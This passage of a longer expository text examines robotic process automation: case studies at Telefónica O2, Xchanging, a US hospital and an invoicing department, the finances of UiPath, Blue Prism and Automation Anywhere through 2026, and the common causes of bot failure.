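| Its visible label changes | Works unless the label is one of the stored strings | May stop or click something else | Usually finds no match |
| Its colour or size changes | Works if the HTML around it stays the same | Works | Often works, but a new icon needs a new screenshot |

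### Checking what happened after the click

Chang, Yeh and Miller (2010), in *GUI Testing Using Computer Vision*, extended Sikuli so that software testers could check whether an action had the intended effect. They first interviewed four testing professionals, who complained that scripts relying on fixed positions failed after a redesign and that many elements had no names for a script to use. With the extension, a script for a video player can click the play button, which it finds from a picture, and report an error if the pause button does not replace it.

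The tool could also create these checks from a demonstration. It recorded the user's mouse and keyboard actions along with about five screenshots a second. For each click, it cut out an 80-by-50-pixel area around the pointer and used it as the picture of the button. It then compared the screens before and after the click and turned whatever had changed into a check for later runs.

However, a recording cannot show which changes matter. If the computer's clock advanced a minute during the demonstration, the tool could treat the new time as a result of the click and look for it again. Chang and colleagues suggested that the user mark the boundary of the application so that the tool could ignore everything outside it. If a program was slow, a screenshot taken just after the click might not show the result yet, so they suggested waiting until the screen changed significantly.

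## Telefónica O2: an early large programme of office bots

CoScripter's keenest users each kept a few scripts running. A company that wants bots to handle hundreds of thousands of customer requests a month also has to divide the requests among many machines, restart failed runs and record what each bot did. Telefónica O2, the second-largest mobile operator in the United Kingdom, began building a programme on that scale in 2010, using software from the British vendor Blue Prism.

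*Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015), a working paper from the London School of Economics, describes the programme. By April 2015, O2 had automated 15 core processes and had more than 160 bots handling 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month. The paper puts the three-year return on investment at 650 to 800 per cent.

### What O2 wanted

A back office does the work behind a service, such as updating customers' records and correcting their bills. In 2004 O2 began to move much of this work to an outsourcing firm in India. By 2009 the equivalent of 375 full-time employees did this work in India and 50 in Britain. Little was left to move, Indian wages were rising, and monthly transactions had grown from about 400,000 to more than a million. O2 also paid largely by the hour, so the firm had no reason to look for ways to work fewer hours.

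Wayne Butterfield, the head of back office services, wanted to halve the number of staff, the average response time and the number of calls from customers about late or faulty work. He looked first for work that O2 could stop doing. For years, people had checked hundreds of thousands of orders to make sure they had gone out, although the order process was 99.99 per cent accurate. O2 dropped the check rather than have a bot do it faster. Dropping and simplifying processes cut headcount by ten per cent without any bots.

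### The pilot and the IT department

O2's head of finance told Butterfield about Blue Prism. In 2010, O2 arranged a trial to test whether a bot could work with its systems without breaking them, whether the work was good enough and whether the savings justified the cost.

For its pilot, O2 chose two processes with many cases and few decisions: SIM swaps, which move a customer's number to a new SIM, and adding a credit to a customer's account after somebody had calculated the amount. Blue Prism's consultants configured a bot with its own login name and password and ran it on test accounts containing real data. According to Lacity and colleagues, the bot did the tasks perfectly, and the pilot was over within two weeks. This was good evidence that the bot could operate O2's screens, but a short run on test accounts could not show how it would handle unusual customers.

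The bot worked so fast that O2's fraud and security team searched for an intruder. Butterfield had not told the IT department about the trial, and he nearly lost his job. He later said he would probably do the same again, because asking for permission could delay a project for years.

The IT department saw no need for Blue Prism because it already had a business process management system (BPMS), a tool that software developers use to build applications that carry cases through a process. It also thought Blue Prism was an old-style screen scraper, like the unsupported macros that employees wrote for themselves. Lacity and colleagues call this a mistake, and Blue Prism did offer central control that home-made macros lack. However, Blue Prism still depended on the screens staying the same.

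To settle the matter, another team automated SIM swaps and one similar process with the BPMS. This took three weeks, not much longer than the pilot. But O2 expected automating ten processes to pay for itself in ten months with bots, compared with up to three years with the BPMS. Over three years, it forecast a net gain of nearly £1 million from the bots and none from the BPMS.

The difference came from labour. The BPMS needed developers from the IT department, whereas the back office could move its own staff from process improvement to automation without affecting its budget. Those staff were still paid and gave up other useful work, so a comparison that counts only the developers' time as a cost favours the bots.

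### From 20 bots to 160

O2 asked for bids and received six, but only Blue Prism's offered RPA. O2 also invited the Indian firm to run the automation and share the gains. The firm made its money from cheaper labour, and it understandably declined after studying the idea for six months.

Two back-office employees with no experience of automation took a week's course and then worked beside a Blue Prism consultant for about a month. After about twelve weeks they needed almost no help. With a third colleague who joined later, they automated credit checks, order processing and other work that made up about 35 per cent of back-office transactions. The number of bots rose from 20 to 75 and then to more than 160. By the end of 2016 they were processing over a million transactions a month, according to Cutter Consortium, a publisher of business research.

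O2 ran the bots on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical server, and these caused more trouble than the scripts. At first the bots took two to three times as long as people, partly because the virtual machines were in Glasgow while the systems they operated were in London and Slough. O2 needed about 16 weeks to fix the speed. One virtual machine coordinated all the others. This setup worked for 20 bots but failed when the number quadrupled, and Butterfield considered it underpowered.

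### The parts of an RPA platform

An RPA platform is the set of programs around the scripts. Blue Prism's manuals cover later versions than the one O2 started with, but they show what each part does.

Staff write the scripts in a design tool. Blue Prism's tool has two halves. One, Process Studio, contains the steps of the business process as a flowchart, for example "find the customer, assign the new SIM, remove the bar". The other contains the details of each application. According to Blue Prism's *Object Studio*, these include read and write stages that fetch and enter data, navigate stages that click buttons and open menus, and wait stages that check whether the application is ready.

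The result is a reusable object for each application. An object for a billing system might contain the actions "log in", "find account" and "remove bar", which any process can use. If the billing system's search button moves, somebody repairs the object once instead of repairing each process. But a mistake in the object affects every process that uses it.

Staff watch the work queues and the bots from a screen called Control Room. They can start bots by hand or have a scheduler start them. Blue Prism's *Components and minimum requirements* explains that a server allocates the scheduled processes and a database stores the scripts, the bots' credentials and a log of each run.

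The bots run on the virtual machines. O2 counted each software licence as one robot, so the figure of 160 measures its capacity to run scripts, not how many different scripts it had.

### One SIM swap

Suppose a customer has lost her phone. O2 has put a bar on her account so that nobody else can make calls, and it has posted her a new SIM. A bot now has to check her details, assign the new SIM to her number and remove the bar. The steps and times here are invented, but the queue works as Blue Prism's manuals describe. The record of her request might look like this:

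```
09:14  Pending                       request 8813
09:20  Locked     00-Started         bot 7
09:21  Locked     01-Details checked
09:22  Locked     02-SIM assigned
09:26  Exception  02-SIM assigned    System: billing not responding
09:31  Locked     02-SIM assigned    bot 12
09:32  Exception  02-SIM assigned    Business: second bar found
```

The request enters the queue as pending. When bot 7 fetches its next item, the queue returns request 8813 and locks it. Blue Prism's *Work queues* explains that the lock keeps other bots from opening or changing the item. Without the lock, two bots could try to swap the same SIM. After each step, the bot updates the status text, which begins with a number.

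At 09:22 the billing system freezes. The bot's wait stage times out, and the bot closes the application and tries again. A technical director at Blue Prism says in the company's *Getting Started* forum that such loops typically stop after three retries. The bot then records a system exception, which means the technology failed, and moves on to another customer's request.

By default, an exception ends the work on an item, but the queue can offer the item again automatically if somebody has switched this on. Here bot 12 picks up the failed item at 09:31, reads the status "02-SIM assigned" and skips to the bar. Blue Prism's *Work Queues Guide* recommends using the status this way so that a retry does not repeat finished updates. The status can still be out of date if the application freezes just after saving a change, so the script, like the mainframe programs, has to check the account before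 it repeats a step.

Bot 12 finds two bars on the account, one for the lost phone and another for an unpaid bill. The script has no rule for the second, so the bot records a business exception, meaning the case itself falls outside the rules, and moves on. UiPath's *Business Exception Vs Application Exception* also distinguishes between these two kinds of exception for a rival product, where the type affects whether the platform retries the case.

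An employee then opens the item and sees from its status that the new SIM is in place, so she only has to decide about the bars. If nobody is responsible for reading the exceptions, the customer remains without a working phone while the bots clear the rest of the queue.

None of this helps when a bot detects no problem. When O2 took advance orders for the iPhone, some excited customers ordered it several times. A person would probably have realised that each wanted one phone, but the bot sent them several. Each order followed the rules, so the bot had no exception to report. Butterfield said O2 had to add "common sense" rules to processes whose rules had seemed sufficient when people applied them.

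### Choosing a process

Lacity and colleagues, much like other researchers, recommend automating processes that have many transactions, a standard procedure, fixed rules and a settled history. A standard procedure means that one script can serve every department. Fixed rules matter because an experienced clerk's judgement usually cannot be put into a flowchart. A settled process has known steps and costs, and is less likely to change soon after it is automated. Butterfield added that the process should have a clear beginning and end.

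A process with many steps can still suit a bot if rules cover those steps. The paper also argues that compliance risks are small because the platform logs every action. A log would show afterwards that a customer had received three iPhones, but it would not have prevented the error.

O2 reduced the choice to one test, whether automation would save at least three full-time employees. The saving depends on the number of cases and the time each takes a person. If one employee works 37.5 hours, or 2,250 minutes, a week, then:

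employees saved = cases per week × minutes per case / 2,250

Three employees work a total of 6,750 minutes a week. A process with 1,000 cases a week reaches that total if each case takes a person nearly seven minutes. With 30 cases a day, or 150 a week, each case has to take 45 minutes. O2's rough guide set lower thresholds of about 1,000 simple cases a week or 30 complex ones a day, with a complex case taking half an hour or more. Automating a process at those thresholds might save the work of only about two employees, so O2 still needed its detailed records of how long each process took.

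The formula assumes that the bot finishes every case, so a suitable process has few exceptions. Suppose a process has 10,000 cases a month, and each takes a person four minutes, for a total of 667 hours. Suppose also that the bot hands back only the difficult cases, which take a person fifteen minutes each. If it hands back 7 per cent, people still spend 175 hours a month on them. If it hands back 30 per cent, they spend 750 hours, and the firm would have been better off without the bot.

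It also needs structured input, with the same data in the same place each time, or somebody has to prepare the data first. A bot needs stable screens too, though the paper's list leaves them out.

### The same approach at Xchanging

*Robotic Process Automation at Xchanging* (Willcocks, Lacity and Craig, 2015) describes a second Blue Prism customer, an outsourcing firm that processed premiums and claims for the London insurance market. Xchanging launched four automated processes with ten bots in August 2014, after rejecting several other processes as unsuitable. By June 2015 it had 14 automated processes and 27 bots.

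Xchanging's IT staff were sceptical too, but the company involved them from the start. The business side led the project, and a systems manager from technology worked with it throughout. About twenty people took part at various times, half of them from technology. The figure of three for O2's team includes only developers, so it probably understates the labour behind the programme.

One of Xchanging's bots created premium advice notes, the forms brokers use to submit insurance premiums. Brokers had been sending the data in files with no fixed structure. After automation, a person put the data into a standard template, and the bot then checked it and created the notes. By May 2015, the automated processes were completing 93 per cent of cases, against a target of 80 per cent, and people handled the rest.

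The savings were much smaller than O2's return might suggest. In the study's text they range from 11 to 30 per cent of a process's cost, while its summary table lists 30 per cent as typical. The table also gives the monthly volume as "120,000 cases??", with the question marks in the original. Paul Donaldson, who led the project, gave a figure of about 70,000.

The speed claims are also hard to reconcile. According to the study, a batch of 500 notes that used to take days took around 30 minutes after automation. In a footnote, however, the bot took five minutes to process 25 notes, compared with two hours and five minutes for a person. At that rate, a single bot would need 100 minutes for 500 notes. Either figure is a large improvement, but they cannot both describe one bot working in the same way.

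Donaldson's 70,000 cases come to about 2,600 a month for each of 27 bots, close to O2's 2,500 to 3,100 per bot. At O2's rates, a bot running day and night would finish one case every 14 to 17 minutes, although the advice notes took only 12 seconds each. Many bots must therefore have worked on much longer cases or stood idle much of the time. Spare bots are useful when a new phone goes on sale, but the firm needs a licence for each.

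### How far to trust the returns

Both papers acknowledge Blue Prism as the "launch sponsor" of the research. Blue Prism employees comment throughout, and some of the diagrams come from the company. Most of the evidence about O2's results comes from Butterfield, who had staked his job on the project. Lacity and colleagues say they want to research automation objectively, but also that they put the results first "to convince potential RPA adopters" of its value. Nobody independent of the project publicly checked the savings. The sponsorship doesn't make the figures false, and the paper openly reports the duplicate iPhones and the overloaded machines.

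On the usual definition, a return of 650 per cent means that £100 of spending brings back the £100 and another £650. The O2 paper gives neither the total cost nor the saving, so readers cannot repeat the calculation. Butterfield mentioned savings of "two, three, or four million", without giving a period. If he meant £4 million over three years, a return of at least 650 per cent would put the total cost at no more than about £530,000, which is very little for three years of licences, servers, consultants and two or three developers. He may have meant savings per year, or the calculation may have left out costs such as the developers' salaries.

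Other accounts do not settle the matter. SSON's *The ABC of RPA* (2014), an advertisement for Butterfield's talk to a network of back-office managers, claimed benefits of over £500,000 in the first year. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefonica O2* (Lacity and Willcocks, 2016), the management-journal version of the study, reports annual returns of up to 200 per cent, which is less than the 217 to 267 per cent a year obtained by dividing the earlier figures by three.

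The jobs estimate is also uncertain. In early 2015, the Indian firm had about 250 full-time employees on O2's remaining back-office work, and the paper estimates that it would have needed nearly 500 without automation. The higher figure depends on how much extra work O2's growth would have created and how many people would have done it.

Firms with successful programmes are also more likely to invite researchers in than firms whose bots have stalled. Lacity and Willcocks (2017), in *Smart Service Automation*, drew on surveys of 143 outsourcing professionals, 48 interviews and 20 firms' experiences of adoption, a much broader base than one company. Even so, they attribute the benefits they describe to "the successful organizations we researched". The O2 study is good evidence that three developers could automate a third of a large back office's transactions, but it cannot show what an average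 firm would earn. In Outsourcing Journal's *The IT Function and RPA*, Willcocks said that take-up had been surprisingly slow before it accelerated in 2016, despite the considerable benefits his team had found. Resistance from IT departments like O2's may explain some of the delay, but other firms may also have doubted that they would see the same returns.

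## UiPath, Blue Prism and Automation Anywhere: the industry from 2012 to 2026

When O2 tried its first bots in 2010, the industry was not yet called "robotic process automation". Patrick Geary, Blue Prism's head of marketing, usually gets the credit for the term, which the company began to use around 2012. The name suited the product because buyers could compare a robot's yearly cost with a clerk's salary.

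Blue Prism and its two largest specialist rivals, Automation Anywhere and UiPath, are all older than the term "robotic process automation". David Moss and Alastair Bathgate founded Blue Prism in Britain in 2001. Automation Anywhere started in San Jose, California, in 2003 as Tethys Solutions. Daniel Dines and Marius Tîrcă started UiPath in Bucharest in 2005 as DeskOver, and the company released its first line of desktop automation tools only in 2013. In 2021, investors valued UiPath at $35 billion. By December 2026, its shares were worth about $6 billion, although its revenue had nearly tripled since 2021.

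### Licences, consultants and old systems

Vendors have usually charged for each unattended bot and for each person who uses an attended one. The licence covers a period of time, so an idle bot costs as much as a busy one. Customers therefore want to keep a few bots busy, while vendors earn more if they can find work for another. UiPath also earned money from support and maintenance and from services, according to Tunguz, an investor who analysed the accounts the company published before its share offering.

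Consultancies and other partners did much of the selling. A consultancy might study a client's processes, recommend some for automation, resell the licences and charge for building the bots. UiPath warned investors that it relied on such partners for a substantial amount of its revenue, both in the prospectus for its share offering, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2021), and in its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). Partners let a young vendor reach large firms quickly, but a partner that charges for its time has less reason than the customer to keep a project small.

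Vendors told customers they could automate their old systems without replacing them. That made bots easy to approve, but each bot also gave the customer another reason to keep an old program, because replacing the program would mean rebuilding the bot.

Customers usually began with a few bots and bought more later. UiPath measured this with its net retention rate, which compares what a group of customers is paying now with what the same group, including those who have since left, was paying a year earlier. In January 2021 the rate was 145 per cent, so the group was paying $145 for every $100 it had been paying a year earlier. Over the same year, UiPath's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscription and maintenance contracts, grew by $229 million, of which about $158 million came from existing customers.

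### The boom, from 2016 to 2021

Blue Prism was the first of the three to go public. It joined AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, in March 2016 at a value of £48.5 million, and its shares rose 44 per cent on the first day. Automation Anywhere stayed private and raised $840 million in 2018 and 2019. The last of these rounds, led by the investment arm of Salesforce, a maker of sales and customer-service software, valued the company at nearly $7 billion.

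UiPath's value rose fastest.

| Date | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | $153 million | $1.1 billion |
| September 2018 | $225 million | $3 billion |
| April 2019 | $568 million | $7 billion |
| July 2020 | $225 million | $10.2 billion |
| February 2021 | $750 million | $35 billion |

Each of these valuations is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares. In February 2021, investors paid $750 million for about 2 per cent of UiPath, which valued the whole company at $35 billion.

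According to the UiPath prospectus, revenue rose 81 per cent in the year to January 2021, from $336.2 million to $607.6 million. The net loss fell from $519.9 million, or about $1.55 for every dollar of revenue, to $92.4 million. The company had 7,968 customers, including 63 per cent of the *Fortune* Global 500, a list of the world's largest companies by revenue. Even so, the February valuation was about 58 times annual revenue, which only years of very fast growth could justify.

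When UiPath offered shares to the public in April 2021, it first proposed a price of $43 to $50 each. Renaissance Capital (2021), a research firm that follows share offerings, calculated that the middle of this range valued the company at $26.0 billion, about a quarter less than its private valuation in February. Demand was strong enough for UiPath to raise the range and then sell the shares at $56. At that price, the same number of shares was worth about $31 billion, still below the February valuation.

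Buyers paid about $1.54 billion in total. Existing owners sold more than half the shares, and UiPath received $692.4 million after costs. Dines, the chief executive, kept about 88 per cent of the votes through a special class of shares. The price rose another 23 per cent on the first day of trading.

### What the market forecasts counted

The prospectus cited the research firm IDC, which estimated the market for "intelligent process automation" at $17 billion by the end of 2020 and forecast growth of about 16 per cent a year, to $30 billion by the end of 2024. It also included UiPath's estimate of its own opportunity, at more than $60 billion, and an estimate of about $65 billion from the consultancy Bain.

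IDC's category must have included much more than office bots, because UiPath's revenue for the year to January 2021 and Blue Prism's for 2020 add up to roughly $790 million, less than 5 per cent of IDC's $17 billion. Over the next four years, UiPath's revenue grew 135 per cent, to about $1.43 billion, while IDC had forecast that the market would grow 76 per cent, to $30 billion. UiPath's sales alone are not enough to tell whether the market reached that size.

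UiPath's own estimate generously assumed that every firm worldwide with at least 200 employees would spend as much as one of its high-paying customers of similar size. The company sorted these firms into three groups by size. For each group, it took its customers who paid at least $10,000 a year and multiplied the 90th percentile of their annual payments by the number of firms in the group.

If ten customers of similar size pay $10,000, $20,000 and so on up to $100,000, their average is $55,000, but the 90th percentile is about $90,000. UiPath's method assumes that every firm of that size will pay about $90,000, including firms that have never bought a bot. The result is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. In the year to January 2026, UiPath's revenue was still under 3 per cent of $60 billion.

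### The claim that RPA was dead

In 2019, during this boom, Phil Fersht of the research firm HFS declared RPA dead. The claim drew attention because HFS had helped make the technology known to outsourcing buyers. Fersht argued that firms were using bots to keep old processes running instead of redesigning them. He expected platforms that combined bots with other kinds of automation and AI to replace separate bot products.

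Customers kept buying over the next two years, so he was wrong if he meant that they would stop. UiPath's revenue grew by 81 per cent in the year to January 2021, and its existing customers increased their spending by nearly half. A brief fashion could produce such growth, but UiPath's sales kept growing for five more years, to about $1.77 billion in the year to October 2026.

Fersht was more accurate about the product. By 2026, UiPath described itself as a leader in "business orchestration and automation" and sold document processing, software testing and AI agents alongside its bots. In its annual report, the company still calls its original RPA product the foundation of the platform. The bots have survived as one part of a larger package, much as he predicted, though the vendors had their own commercial reasons to widen the range.

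### Bots from larger software firms

One of those reasons was competition from companies that already sold software to the same customers. These large firms entered the market mostly by buying small specialists. SAP, whose software runs many companies' accounts and supply chains, bought the French firm Contextor in 2018. Microsoft bought Softomotive in 2020, and IBM bought the Brazilian firm WDG Automation that year. In 2021 ServiceNow, which sells software for IT departments, bought Intellibot. Salesforce, which had invested in Automation Anywhere less than two years earlier, also bought Servicetrace in 2021 through its subsidiary MuleSoft.

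A software vendor can add a bot to a customer's existing contract at little extra cost. Microsoft went furthest by making the desktop version of Power Automate available to Windows 10 users at no additional charge in March 2021. An employee could then record and run a simple attended bot for free. Running bots unattended or managing them centrally still required a paid licence, so a programme like O2's would not have been free.

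Bundling cut most of the price of the simplest bot, but its effect on large contracts is harder to measure because buyers negotiate those privately. UiPath's recurring revenue per customer rose from about $73,000 in January 2021 to about $195,000 in October 2026, which does not suggest a collapse. But customers may have paid less for each bot and bought more bots or other products, so the average does not show how the price of a single bot changed.

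The effect may have been greater on small buyers, since a small firm with two or three simple bots has the most to gain from a free tool. UiPath had 10,753 customers in January 2025. MarketBeat's *UiPath Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* puts the number at about 10,250 in October 2026 and reports that most of the customers lost were among the smallest accounts, but it gives no reasons for the departures.

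### The sale of Blue Prism

Blue Prism was the first of the three to lose its independence. In September 2021 it agreed to a takeover by Vista Equity Partners, an American investment firm, for £1.095 billion. Vista planned to merge it with TIBCO Software, which it also owned. SS&C Technologies, which makes software for banks and fund managers, then offered more. Shareholders accepted, and SS&C completed the purchase in March 2022 for about £1.25 billion.

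That was about nine times Blue Prism's 2020 revenue and roughly 26 times its value when it went public six years earlier, although the company had issued new shares since. Thirteen months before SS&C completed its purchase, private investors had valued UiPath at 58 times revenue. UiPath's fast growth explains part of the difference, but the price for Blue Prism indicated how much a buyer would pay for a mature RPA business.

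### UiPath's profits and its falling share price

UiPath (2026) reported its first full year of profit under US accounting rules (GAAP) for the year to January 2026. Its operating income, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business, was $57 million on revenue of $1.611 billion. The company also reported an adjusted operating income of $370 million, which leaves out certain costs, notably the shares it gives to employees. Those shares are a cost to the other owners, so the GAAP figure is a better measure of profit.

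UiPath continued to improve, with GAAP operating income of $80 million in the three months to October 2026, up from $13 million in the same months of 2025 (UiPath, 2026). The table compares the company's position at the height of the boom with that in late 2026.

| | Early 2021 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the latest twelve months | $608 million | about $1.77 billion |
| Latest yearly growth in revenue | 81% | 12% (one quarter) |
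| Customers | 7,968 | about 10,250 |
| Net retention rate | 145% | 108% |
| Value of the company | $35 billion | about $6 billion |
| Value divided by revenue | 58 | 3.4 |

The later market value is the closing price on 3 December 2026, $11.41, multiplied by the number of shares in March of that year. The price was about 80 per cent below the $56 that buyers paid in 2021. Investors in 2021 had paid for years of growth at something like 81 per cent, and the business was still growing, but only by 12 or 13 per cent a year. Much of the slowdown came from existing customers, who, as measured by the net retention rate, had been increasing their spending by nearly half each year and now increased it by less than a tenth.

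Worries about AI also moved UiPath's share price. Dina (2026), in *UiPath shares rebound as Wall Street warms to its AI-agent pivot*, reports a steep slide in 2026, with a low near $9, and describes AI as a threat to UiPath's original market. The shares recovered to $18.22 by early September, then fell to $15.19 in one day after UiPath published its quarterly results, and to $10.96 by 20 November.

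On 3 December, UiPath forecast revenue of $502 million to $507 million for the next quarter. Analysts had expected about $520 million, and the shares dropped another 8.5 per cent after the market closed. The company blamed exchange rates for $13 million of the shortfall. Adding that amount back would still leave the forecast slightly below expectations, according to AskTraders' *UiPath Shares Drop 8.5% After Hours on Weak Q4 Revenue Guidance*.

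### Maestro, WorkHQ and the turn to AI agents

All three vendors now sell software that coordinates bots with AI agents. UiPath's product, Maestro, represents a process as a flowchart and assigns each step to a bot, an API, an AI agent or a person. *Orchestration agentique*, an article in the French trade publication LeMagIT, gives the example of a mortgage application. An agent reads the borrower's documents, finds that some information is missing and drafts an email asking for it. An employee approves the email before it goes out.

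The agents mostly handle exceptions. If the same exception keeps occurring, Maestro can suggest a new branch in the flowchart. A person has to approve the change, and from then on the case follows a fixed rule again.

UiPath launched Maestro, the product at the centre of its strategy, in April 2025. About a year later, according to company figures published in LeMagIT, around 100 of UiPath's more than 10,000 customers had adopted it and more than 2,000 had tested it. Around the same time, UiPath (2026) told investors that its agent products were "moving from pilot to production". That claim can be consistent with the adoption figures, but the figures give a much better sense of the scale.

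The customers that LeMagIT names were already heavy users of bots, with 500 to 1,300 or more each. The aerospace company Safran had taken two months to rebuild an application for handling orders and payments. Its spokesperson said that processing was twice as fast and that software licences cost a tenth as much. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, had only a plan to process 600,000 supplier invoices a month once its system was running at full scale.

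UiPath presents agents as an addition to its bots, not a replacement. Vikram Kakumani, its deputy chief technology officer, told LeMagIT that agents were the quickest way to collect information from many airlines' websites, because each site has a different layout. For repetitive work he recommended bots, partly because they cost less. UiPath also sells Healing Agent, which combines the two. The bot follows its script until something fails, and an AI agent then tries to get it past the problem. Kakumani said the company had not seen agents replace RPA in this kind of work. UiPath sells both, so his view needs to be checked by independent tests.

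New announcements came faster than figures on use. In September 2026, UiPath launched Cartographer, which records how employees do a task, including how they handle unusual cases, and produces an automated version of it (Deutscher, 2026, *UiPath introduces new workflow automation, software testing features*). In December, Dines said that AI had been part of 17 of the quarter's 20 largest deals. Such a deal could be almost entirely for AI agents, or it could be a large order for bots with a small AI component.

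SS&C announced WorkHQ, Blue Prism's product for coordinating agents, bots and people, in April 2026. WorkHQ competes directly with Maestro, but its launch does not show how many customers have moved their work to it.

Automation Anywhere was still a private company in late 2026 and was buying other firms. In November 2025 it acquired Aisera, which makes AI agents for staff and customer support. A year later it completed its purchase of Boost.ai, a Norwegian company whose software answers customers by text and voice (Automation Anywhere, 2026). It claimed more than 4,000 customers and nearly half a billion runs a year. The number of runs combines AI agents with ordinary automations, so it doesn't show how much work the agents do.

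In April 2026, Automation Anywhere (2026) said that AI products made up 61 per cent of its software bookings in the latest quarter. Bookings are signed contracts, and customers may not use the software until long afterwards. The company also decides which products count as AI. It claimed a tenth consecutive quarter of profit, but on an adjusted measure. UiPath's adjusted profit in the year to January 2026 was more than six times its profit under standard accounting rules (GAAP), so Automation Anywhere's claim does not show that it is profitable under GAAP. Its announcement gave no revenue figure.

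Vendors are also changing how they charge. Some of UiPath's largest contracts now combine a platform fee with payments that depend on results. Automation Anywhere (2026) announced its largest contract of this type in July, with revenue to follow only as the customer put the software into use. These contracts move some of the risk of a failed project from the customer to the vendor, but the two sides first have to agree on what a result is worth. According to MarketBeat, UiPath's finance chief said this could lengthen negotiations. Some of the projects also involve replacing or modernising whole systems, an expense that bots had once helped customers avoid. UiPath said these deals could take up to twelve months to close, compared with three to six for an ordinary automation project.

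## A hospital and an invoicing department: why bots break and what upkeep costs

Vendors' accounts show what customers paid for licences, but not how much work the customers did to keep their bots running. *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (Wornow, Narayan and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital and a large business-to-business company that both found this work a heavy burden. The Stanford researchers interviewed business leaders in several industries who had led RPA projects, and chose these two organisations as case studies. Each took more than a year to put its first bot into service and then decided not to extend RPA to other work.

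Wornow and colleagues were proposing a replacement for RPA built on a language model, so they had a reason to choose troubled projects. Their figures are also their interviewees' estimates, not measurements from the bots' logs. The O2 study, which Blue Prism sponsored, leaned in favor of RPA.

### The hospital: one day a week

An American hospital collects much of its income from insurers. Staff check that a patient has cover, ask the insurer to approve some treatments in advance and submit claims afterwards. Much of this work is repetitive and follows rules, so it looks ideal for a bot.

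The hospital's managers estimated that their bot took about 18 months and tens of thousands of dollars to develop and deploy. Staff and the vendor discussed each procedure repeatedly because they had to reduce it to steps that were "always true". An instruction such as "copy the policy number" is not always true if some patients have two policies.

The finished bot handled two narrow tasks, for one insurer and one department. It saved about 0.2 of a full-time post, or one day a week. If a post costs $60,000 a year, the bot saves $12,000 a year, and one that cost $50,000 would take more than four years to pay for itself, even with no repairs.

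This bot did need repairs, because quarterly changes to the hospital's electronic record system and constant changes to the insurers' websites broke it. The hospital was short of staff, so it paid the vendor to maintain the bot. Its own managers still checked by hand that the results complied with the rules. It is unclear whether the estimated saving accounts for their time. If it does not, an hour and a half of checking a day would cancel the saving.

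### The invoicing department: from 20 posts to 5

The company's bot had a harder task. Before the company could process invoices, analysts had to find the relevant data in customers' contracts and enter it in the finance system, which could take 40 minutes per contract. The contracts differed depending on the product, the customer and when they were written.

The company signed a $150,000 contract with an RPA vendor, paid consultants another $100,000 and assigned three full-time employees to connect the bot to its systems. More than 12 months passed before the bot went live. The main difficulties were defining the procedure accurately and learning the vendor's programming tools.

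The bot was 60 per cent accurate at first, and it took another six months to reach 95 per cent. Five people working with the bot could then do what had taken 20. Two full-time employees monitored it, fixing faults, adding new input formats and inspecting the results. Wornow and colleagues do not make clear whether these two are among the five, so the company saved either 15 posts or 13. An outside firm also reviewed batches of results by hand.

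On these figures the bot was a good investment. At $60,000 a post, the initial cost was about $430,000, including a year's work by three employees, while 13 posts are worth $780,000 a year. The company would recover its money in about seven months, leaving aside later licence fees and the outside reviewers. It still declined to automate anything else with RPA because the project had been too painful. It also thought only about half of the other work it wanted to automate was feasible. A return-on-investment figure like O2's would not show how painful the project was or how much other work the company thought it could automate.

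The two cases are easy to confuse. The paper's summary gives set-up costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars for both organisations, but the hospital estimated tens of thousands. The accuracy figures come only from the invoicing company.

### Small errors over many steps

The more steps a scripted bot has to complete, the more likely it is to fail, and the same is true of an agent trained by behavioural cloning. If each of 20 steps works 99.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole run succeeds about 90 per cent of the time (0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90).

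| Success rate per step | Failures per step | Success rate for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 1 in 40 | 60% |
| 99.5% | 1 in 200 | 90% |
| 99.74% | 1 in 390 | 95% |
| 99.95% | 1 in 2,000 | 99% |

If the invoicing bot had 20 steps, each step had to fail about a tenth as often for the bot to get from 60 to 95 per cent. That helps to explain why the improvement took six months.

This calculation works for random failures, such as those caused by a page that occasionally loads slowly. But a redesigned screen makes the same step fail in every run until somebody repairs the script. A bot with an average success rate of 90 per cent over a year may therefore have worked perfectly for most of the year and not at all for five weeks.

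At 95 per cent accuracy, a bot that processes 1,000 invoices gets 50 wrong. One wrong invoice could cost the company tens of thousands of dollars. Even at $10,000 each, 50 undetected errors would cost $500,000. Two monitors at $60,000 each would pay for themselves by catching 12 such errors a year.

The number of wrong invoices was probably lower, since the 5 per cent may include cases where the bot stopped and asked for help. Those cases take some of an analyst's time, but only silent failures lead to a wrong invoice. Because nobody knows in advance which results are wrong, people have to check all of them. If each check takes five minutes, checking 1,000 results takes 83 hours, compared with 667 hours to enter them by hand at 40 minutes each. An unreliable bot can therefore save a lot of labour if people keep checking its work. The case study gives no error rate for the analysts, so it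 is unknown whether the bot made more mistakes than they did.

### Five causes of breakage

A bot usually stops when something it needs is missing, but it is more likely to fail silently when it finds something that only looks right.

| Cause | The bot stops if | The bot fails silently if |
|---|---|---|
| Changed screen | No element matches the selector | A different element now matches |
| Slow loading | The time limit runs out | The previous case is still on the screen |
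| Unusual input | A required value is missing and the script checks for it | Another value fits the expected format |
| Changed business rule | The application rejects the old procedure | The application still accepts it |
| Expired password | The application refuses the sign-in | Rarely, since no work gets done |

*UFO2* (2025), a paper on desktop automation, warns that reordering buttons or relabelling menus "can silently break automation scripts". A script that relies on position can fail silently when buttons are reordered, but a new label is more likely to stop the bot. The paper also describes commercial tools as depending on pixel regions and window titles, which understates their use of selectors.

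Like a program reading mainframe screens, the hospital's bot could read a slow page too early and record the previous patient's cover.

Unusual input was a constant problem for the invoicing company. A diagram by Wornow and colleagues shows a bot searching a contract for five digits, a hyphen and four more digits, and reporting an error when it finds no match. A false match is worse than an error, and a bot looking for a contract number could make one by copying the customer's nine-digit US postal code, which has the same format.

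Missing data doesn't always stop a bot either. The accounting and consulting firm EY describes an investment bank whose bot emailed confirmations of the day's trades to customers. The bank discovered that the email address fields were empty. A check for empty fields would have made this an ordinary exception.

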